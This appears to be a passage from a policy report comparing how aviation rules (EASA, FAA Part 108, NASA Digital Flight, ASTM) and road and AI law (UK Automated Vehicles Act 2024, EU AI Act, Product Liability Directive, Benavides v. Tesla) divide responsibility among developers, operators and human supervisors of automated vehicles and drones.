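In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the human end user in a level 3 operation may be remote or "not present during the operation". This difference matters for responsibility because a remote supervisor can sometimes intervene, although perhaps too late. If nobody is present, people must carry out every human duty before or after the flight, or through the organisation that runs it.

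EASA has not yet decided who should take on those duties. Its conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for decisions under advanced automation. That is a sensible question for an early meeting, but a company might well name whichever party costs it least, so EASA will eventually need its own view.

### The American drone proposal

American companies generally have to keep their drones in sight of a pilot or observer unless the FAA grants them a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists package delivery, farming and aerial surveying among the intended uses. The drones could fly up to 400 feet above the ground and weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their cargo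 (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025).

The people who oversee these flights would not need a pilot's licence. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the operator would train them and that most of the compliance burden would move from individual pilots to the operator. The NAAA, which represents agricultural aviation, describes two new posts that would divide the work, an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and a flight coordinator who oversees individual aircraft.

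The titles are confusing because this report uses "supervisor" for the job of the flight coordinator, who in the medicine-delivery service would watch the drones from the control room. The operations supervisor would be a manager who ensures that training and procedures are adequate, and who might decide that the drones should not fly on December evenings. This role is closer to that of a British duty holder, though how close would depend on whether the company gives the manager enough power to stop profitable flights.

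Commercial UAV News' *The notice of proposed rulemaking for Part 108 is finally here* calls the change a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability. The change suits a business in which software does most of the flying and one person may watch several drones. But a pilot's licence is independent evidence that its holder is competent. Uber's trouble with supervisors it trained itself suggests the FAA would need to inspect operators' training closely. CSIS worries that the FAA may not have enough inspectors, and finds little in the proposal about maintenance standards.

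For the drone itself, the proposal relies on a declaration of compliance, in which the manufacturer states that its design meets the required standards. An airliner also needs the FAA's own finding of compliance. A declaration is quicker and cheaper, and may be reasonable for a small drone over farmland. However, its value depends on the quality of the standard used, and the main aviation standard for trained components, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft.

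A companion set of rules, Part 146, would cover companies that supply drones with data. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry association AUVSI, describes certification for these "automated data service providers". They could give operators information on weather, airspace and nearby traffic, according to DRONELIFE. Part 146 could therefore fill one gap between engineering and operations, since it would make these companies answerable to a regulator for outside data before a drone acts on it.

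In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, criticises ambiguous language in the proposed duties and wants more accountability from everyone who makes operational decisions.

The FAA sent its final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The rule's substance was not public at the time (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The agency then missed Congress's 7 December deadline for issuing the rule, which was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The 2025 proposal therefore remains the best guide to the rule, although the final text may well differ.

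### A duty to avoid what you can't see

Drones currently have to keep clear of crewed aircraft. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport, and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

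According to CSIS, the proposal would also require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. If a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter meets a delivery drone over open fields, the drone may have no means of detecting the plane, so the pilot has to spot and avoid the drone while flying close to the ground. The pilot is formally responsible for preventing a collision, but a pilot who can't see the drone in time can't carry out that duty, which in practice leaves it unassigned.

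The pilot could buy a transmitter, and some drone manufacturers want many more aircraft to carry one. These manufacturers consider even the limited detection requirement unrealistic. Groups representing private pilots reply that many older aircraft can't reasonably be expected to add the equipment. One such group, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026.

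CSIS proposes that drones should be able to detect other aircraft themselves wherever they have a meaningful chance of meeting one that doesn't broadcast its position. This seems better than basing the requirement on the population below, because a drone may be more likely to meet a low-flying plane over empty farmland than over a crowded suburb, even though it is more likely to hit someone if it falls on the suburb.

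### NASA's Digital Flight

Digital Flight is a more ambitious idea, in which automation would keep aircraft of all types apart, eventually in all airspace. The work by Lacher and colleagues on accountability was part of this project. At present, pilots under visual flight rules look out for other traffic, while those under instrument flight rules rely mainly on air traffic controllers for separation. Digital Flight would add a third option, in which aircraft would share their positions and planned routes, and software would detect conflicts and choose how to resolve them.

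NASA's researchers suggest 12 types of common practice for such aircraft. One is to defer to aircraft flying under the existing rules. That puts the burden on the newcomer, which is nearly the opposite of what Part 108 would require of the crop-spraying pilot. The researchers also expect the software to use sensors such as radar to find aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

No pilot or controller would act as a backup. Lacher and colleagues explain this by comparing several degrees of human control. A pilot can switch off an autopilot and fly the aircraft. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, can send it to a new waypoint but can't move its control surfaces directly. The computer that controls a modern jet engine has no manual override, so if it fails, the engine fails. A person who can't take over isn't well placed to answer for each manoeuvre, so the scheme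 makes the operator accountable to the regulator instead.

A company that supplied essential traffic data would probably be accountable to both the operator and the regulator, much as an outside repair company is now. The developer's accountability to the operator would be only implicit. An operator whose aircraft had a dangerous encounter might therefore have to explain it to the regulator without clear authority to demand an explanation from the developer, unless their contract granted that authority.

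Lacher and colleagues also want to make the operator's duty measurable. They propose "required conflict management performance", under which the regulator would set a smaller minimum distance between aircraft for operators whose systems perform better.

However, the scheme is unclear about who is accountable when the software is wrong. Under one passage, the operator is accountable for the outcomes of automated separation. Under another, which covers what operators owe one another, the operator's accountability "is satisfied" as long as the aircraft follows the software's guidance. An operator whose aircraft followed bad guidance could cite the second passage against a regulator relying on the first.

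### What would the operator need from the manufacturer?

In a white paper from the standards organisation ASTM, *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, Blanks, Cook and colleagues think it is logical for the operator to remain accountable because it buys, configures, maintains and runs the automation. They compare this to an airline's use of an outside repair company.

They attach conditions, though. The operator must be able to oversee and guide the automation, and must have some understanding of how it makes decisions and how changing its settings would affect them. The manufacturer must state the limits of what the system can do and build it so that it can follow the operator's approved procedures. Blanks and colleagues want industry standards to define the boundary between the manufacturer's and operator's responsibilities. They also want a way to add up the risks that automation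 removes and introduces, since an engineering improvement could create a new operational problem.

Updates would complicate this. If an operator changes a procedure after a dangerous incident, it can tell its pilots the same day. When the procedure is part of the software, the manufacturer has to change the code and get it to the aircraft. Blanks and colleagues ask how the manufacturer could do this quickly but don't have an answer. An operator that can't keep using the old procedure may have to stop flying until the update arrives.

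The pilot in command's power to break flight rules in an emergency doesn't extend to the operator as an organisation. Blanks and colleagues suggest that the operator could write emergency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them. For example, a drone with a failing battery might be allowed to enter restricted airspace to reach an empty field. This would work only for foreseen emergencies, but pilots have the power partly so that they can respond to unforeseen ones.

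Europe may have a similar problem. Blanks and colleagues cite an earlier EASA opinion that "a human is always in command", even if automation controls the aircraft. If nobody is present during a level 3 operation, the human may command the aircraft mostly through instructions given before take-off.

The NASA and ASTM papers agree on operator accountability, but they aren't independent. Lacher and Anna Dietrich, both members of the NASA team, contributed to the ASTM paper, and the NASA paper uses ASTM's definitions. Other ASTM contributors worked for Wing, a drone-delivery company, and Wisk, which is developing air taxis. The contributors know the industry well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

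### Who answers for an error within the approved limits?

Imagine that the medicine-delivery drone uses a trained network to avoid other aircraft. The weather is clear, the drone is in good repair, and the flight coordinator has followed every procedure. A small plane approaches, the network turns the drone towards it, and the two aircraft nearly collide.

Machine learning already has a role in this kind of equipment. According to the FAA's 2024 roadmap, the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning instead of an algorithm designed around particular scenarios. The Part 108 proposal includes a version of ACAS X for small drones in its list of abbreviations.

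The schemes would divide responsibility for the near miss roughly as follows:

| Scheme | Who answers for the flight | Who answers for the network | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's levels | Depends on the human role | Mainly the developer, through its safety evidence | Who takes over the human role at level 3 |
| Part 108 proposal | Operator | Manufacturer, through its declaration | What follows if the design met the standard but still erred |
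| Digital Flight | Operator | Developer, to the regulator if the system is certified | What the operator owes after following bad guidance |
| ASTM paper | Operator, if it can oversee the automation | Manufacturer, for stating the limits | Who answers if the operator can't oversee it |
| FAA roadmap | Not its main subject | Designer and maintainer, unless the law assigns the duty elsewhere | How this fits with the operator's duties |

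The FAA appears to be shifting responsibility to both designers and operators. Its roadmap says that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility shifts from that person to the system's designer. Part 108 would shift much of a pilot's responsibility to the operating company. These positions are compatible if the designer is responsible for how the network behaves and the operator is responsible for the decision to fly with it. After a near miss, though, both could deny responsibility, the operator because it stayed within the limits and the designer because its design met the standard.

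Both might be right, because a performance standard normally allows some errors. If the standard allows the network to mishandle 1 encounter in 1,000, the regulator may in effect have already accepted this near miss. If so, the regulator should have to explain whether the limit was sensible.

The operator is still the best party to respond first, since it has the flight records and can ground the drones that evening. Only the developer can work out why the network turned the wrong way and correct it. Lacher and colleagues separate this kind of accountability, which is mainly about learning from an incident and preventing another, from liability, which courts decide. An operator could reasonably have to explain a near miss without having to pay for a fault in the developer's network.

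### Can operators answer for what they can't inspect?

Making the operator responsible has practical advantages. The regulator knows whom to call and can suspend the operator's permission to fly. A flight coordinator who watches many drones doesn't become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. The operator also chooses the routes, the weather limits and the supplier, so it has many ways to reduce the risk. If it has to answer for near misses, it has a reason to demand good evidence that a drone is safe before buying it.

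The main objection is that an operator can't examine a trained network the way an airline can examine a repair. The airline can send another mechanic to look at the engine, but a delivery company could learn little from a network's weights about how it would handle the next encounter, even if the company hired a data scientist. A small company also has little power to make a large manufacturer hand over its test data.

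Airlines are already responsible for flights that depend on software they don't inspect and aren't expected to, such as the code in an engine computer. But that arrangement depends on a regulator that has checked the manufacturer's work and on engineers who can trace the code to written requirements. The objection is therefore strongest when a trained component enters service on the manufacturer's declaration alone, because it may have had no independent examination.

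Even good records may not tell an operator that its network is unsafe. Suppose 20 small companies fly the same drone, and each has 50 encounters with other aircraft a year. The approved failure rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters, but the real rate is five times as high. Each company would expect 0.25 failures a year, so most would see none:

e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%

The 20 companies together would have 1,000 encounters and expect five failures. They would have about a 73% chance of seeing at least four, compared with 2% if the network met the approved rate. Someone who collected all the records would therefore have a good chance of noticing the problem within a year, while a conscientious operator that had seen no failures would have no reason to suspect it.

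The developer should have to collect those records and tell every operator what they show. It should also have to give operators its test results for different conditions and warn them before it changes the network. It would then be fair to hold the operator responsible for flying in conditions where it knew the network performed poorly. For companies like Wing, which design the drones they fly, this would mostly mean passing information between departments. A company that buys five drones from a catalogue probably needs the law to impose these duties on the manufacturer, which may not agree to them in a contract.

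## How do road-vehicle law and the EU AI Act divide the same duties?

British road law imposes duties on manufacturers that a small drone company might struggle to get them to accept in a contract. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relieves the person in the driving seat of responsibility for the driving and gives most of that responsibility to companies. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of technology and divides duties between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Neither law is fully in force.

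### Three roles instead of a driver

Under section 1 of the British Act, a car passes the "self-driving test" if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat is therefore not a supervisor, and a company can't make an unreliable car pass by adding someone to watch it.

The government would authorise particular features of a car, such as motorway driving, for stated "locations and circumstances", which amount to an operational design domain. The Act then uses three roles:

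| Role | Who might hold it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The carmaker or software developer | Ensure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | A person in the driving seat who isn't driving | Take over when the car asks |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A robotaxi firm | Detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge |

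Every authorised car must have a self-driving entity at all times, and a public register must name it. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the entity to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The entity escapes these sanctions only if the operator's failure to meet its own requirements "wholly caused" the offence, so the entity can still be sanctioned if both companies contributed.

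The Act also makes it a crime for either company to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it must provide. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. The government can require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for its information and can also be prosecuted. The nominated person is a little like a British duty holder, but answers only for the information and not for the whole risk.

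### What the user-in-charge still has to do

A user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, and they remain responsible for tolls and for where the car is parked if they leave it.

A car may also issue a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. The car must keep driving safely during that period and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The user's immunity ends when the period does, except for offences caused by the car not dealing safely with the lack of response. A developer under the British Act therefore has to plan for a person who doesn't react at all, whereas Boeing counted on pilots reacting within four seconds.

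The Act requires that the user get long enough to prepare and take control, but it doesn't set a number of seconds. A user who takes over just before a crash is not guilty of a driving offence if the car caused the danger and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

A user who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. Proving this will probably require the car's records, so the user's defence may depend on data the developer holds.

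### How much of the Act applies?

Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the main scheme for authorising cars and licensing operators, is not yet in force. The official text, updated to 11 June 2026, marks it as "prospective". Only an authorised car can have a user-in-charge, so nobody has the new immunity yet.

The government can't authorise a self-driving car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and Parliament has to approve the first statement. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that consultation on a draft ran until 9 September. The draft would require authorised cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The government plans the full regulations for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

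Some smaller provisions have taken effect. Since January 2026, existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. In May, the government opened a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses but left out the section on civil sanctions for holders who break permit conditions. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market cars to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised the cars as able to drive themselves.

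London's first robotaxi service runs under ordinary private-hire rules rather than the permit scheme (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, with a licensed driver in each car who is legally responsible throughout the journey. When the service began, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

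Removing that driver would also remove the person who handles duties unrelated to driving. In the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), city politicians complain that nobody would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in safely. They also heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. Permit holders will have to publish reports on how they help such passengers and keep people safe. These reports could reveal that nobody has been given these duties, but someone would still have to carry them out.

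Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent before the government grants a permit for a taxi-like service there. If it doesn't reply within six weeks, the Act treats it as having consented, so it has little time to ask who will take over these duties.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act calls the two main parties the provider and the deployer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, glosses them as developers and users. A deployer is normally what aviation would call the operator, though the AI Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers and several other parties. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems:

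| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test the system on data suited to its purpose and setting | Supply suitable input data, as far as it controls them |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Instructions | Explain the system's limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks | Follow the instructions |
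| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Watch the system in use, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

The EU AI Act assigns several duties that otherwise end up with nobody. Article 14 requires the provider to build in the means of human oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to carry it out. Those people must have competence, training, authority and support, but Article 26 doesn't mention whether they have time to respond. A supervisor of ten delivery drones could meet all these requirements and still respond too late. A regulator could reasonably object, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it would help if the instructions for use stated the response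 time.

The AI Act also relies less on independent certification than aviation does. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A substantial modification is one that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A company that retrains a model it bought on its own photographs could acquire all the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. Transferring the duties is sensible because the company that changes a model is usually the only one that knows what it changed. The original provider must normally give the new one the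 information and technical help it needs.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, and that category covers road traffic management.

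Cars are mostly outside this part of the AI Act because Article 2 leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. When EU regulators write new rules for AI in cars, they must take account of the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, but need not consider its deployer duties. A European robotaxi firm would therefore have to look to vehicle and transport law for its day-to-day responsibilities.

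### Who pays for a bad update?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

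Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that a defect arose after the product left their hands if the defect came from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability, much as a deployer who modifies an AI system becomes its provider.

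But the directive only gives a manufacturer a financial reason to issue updates and monitor a model in service. It doesn't oblige anyone to do either, so a regulator can't use it to require updates or monitoring before anyone is hurt.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows how a court may divide liability when a driver and a company both contributed to a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S, equipped with the driver-assistance system Autopilot, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. McGee had bent down to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

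In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which left 67% with McGee. The jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million in total and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's bill was therefore:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

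Tesla argues that it owes much less. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but disagree about whether to count only Tesla's share or the full $129 million. If only Tesla's share counts, the total it owes drops to $172 million. If the full amount counts, the limit on punitive damages is $387 million and the jury's award stands.

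The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued there was no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

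The verdict assigned fault to both McGee and Tesla, whereas prosecutors charged only the supervisor over the Tempe crash. Percentages of fault are used to divide damages, but they don't define each party's duties. McGee had to watch the whole road despite bearing only 67% of the fault, and Tesla can't work out which safeguard to add from its 33% share.

The British Act wouldn't have given McGee immunity, because Autopilot required a driver to pay attention. "Autopilot" isn't among the protected marketing terms that Simmons & Simmons list, but the Act makes it a separate offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

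### An update on a foggy morning

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect stationary vehicles. A British firm uses it in driverless taxis, and a French toll-road company uses it in roadside cameras that close a lane when a vehicle breaks down. The developer has excluded fog with visibility below 100 metres from both uses. It then releases an update that works better at night but often mistakes fog for ordinary haze.

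One morning visibility drops to 60 metres. A taxi doing 50 mph needs about 53 metres to stop, but it detects a broken-down van only at 40 metres and hits it at about 28 mph. In France, the cameras miss another van, so the lane stays open. We assume that both laws are fully in force and that the cameras count as high-risk, as they probably would.

In Britain, the developer is the self-driving entity and has to ensure that the taxi continues to pass the self-driving test. But the test covers only the authorised circumstances, so the developer could argue that the taxi still passes because nobody authorised it to drive in fog. After the crash, the government has stronger grounds to act. A human who hit the van would probably have been driving carelessly, so the crash counts against the developer whatever the weather, and the government could suspend the authorisation. To prevent the crash, though,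 the authorisation would have to require the taxi to stop in fog and the developer to check this after each update. The British Act allows the government to impose such requirements but doesn't specify them.

The taxi firm is responsible for noticing problems during the journey. It can check the weather forecast and recall its cars, but its control-room staff may not know about a patch of fog on one road, and the taxi reports that everything is normal.

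In a private car, the user-in-charge can see fog through the windscreen, but under section 48 they lose their immunity outside the authorised conditions only if they got the feature working there by deliberately interfering with the car, or knew that someone else had. A separate offence applies when the car's own condition makes it obviously dangerous, for instance because ice has covered its cameras, but it probably doesn't cover fog on the road. The user can therefore wait for a transition demand, which the car won't issue if it doesn't recognise the fog. Parliament could require users to watch for bad weather, but that would make them supervisors again, with the attention problems that the Act was meant to avoid.

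In France, the developer is the provider and has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Fog is foreseeable at a fixed camera, so excluding it in the instructions is unlikely to be enough. The provider also has to decide whether the update is a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. The toll-road company has to follow the instructions, which in fog would mean switching to patrols or another way of finding broken-down vehicles. It also needs someone on duty who knows how far drivers can see.

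The duties come out as follows:

| Duty | British Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the failure | Self-driving entity | Provider |
| Notice a problem during use | Taxi firm, but nobody in a private car unless it asks for help | Toll-road company |
| Notice a pattern across many users | Self-driving entity, with government monitoring | Provider |
| Test whether an updated model still recognises excluded weather | Left to later requirements | Provider in general, with no specific test |

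The last duty has no clear holder in Britain and only a vague one in the EU. It is also easy to overlook, because testers have little reason to try a model in weather it isn't supposed to drive in. But a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits, as Koopman and Widen point out, so an update that damages this ability is dangerous even if it improves performance everywhere else.

The injured people would probably receive compensation in both countries, from an insurer in Britain and from the developer in France. To prevent another crash, regulators should make the developer test every update in fog as well as in clear weather, and check that the taxi stops and that the cameras call for help. The developer should also fit a separate visibility sensor, so that detecting fog doesn't depend on the model alone.
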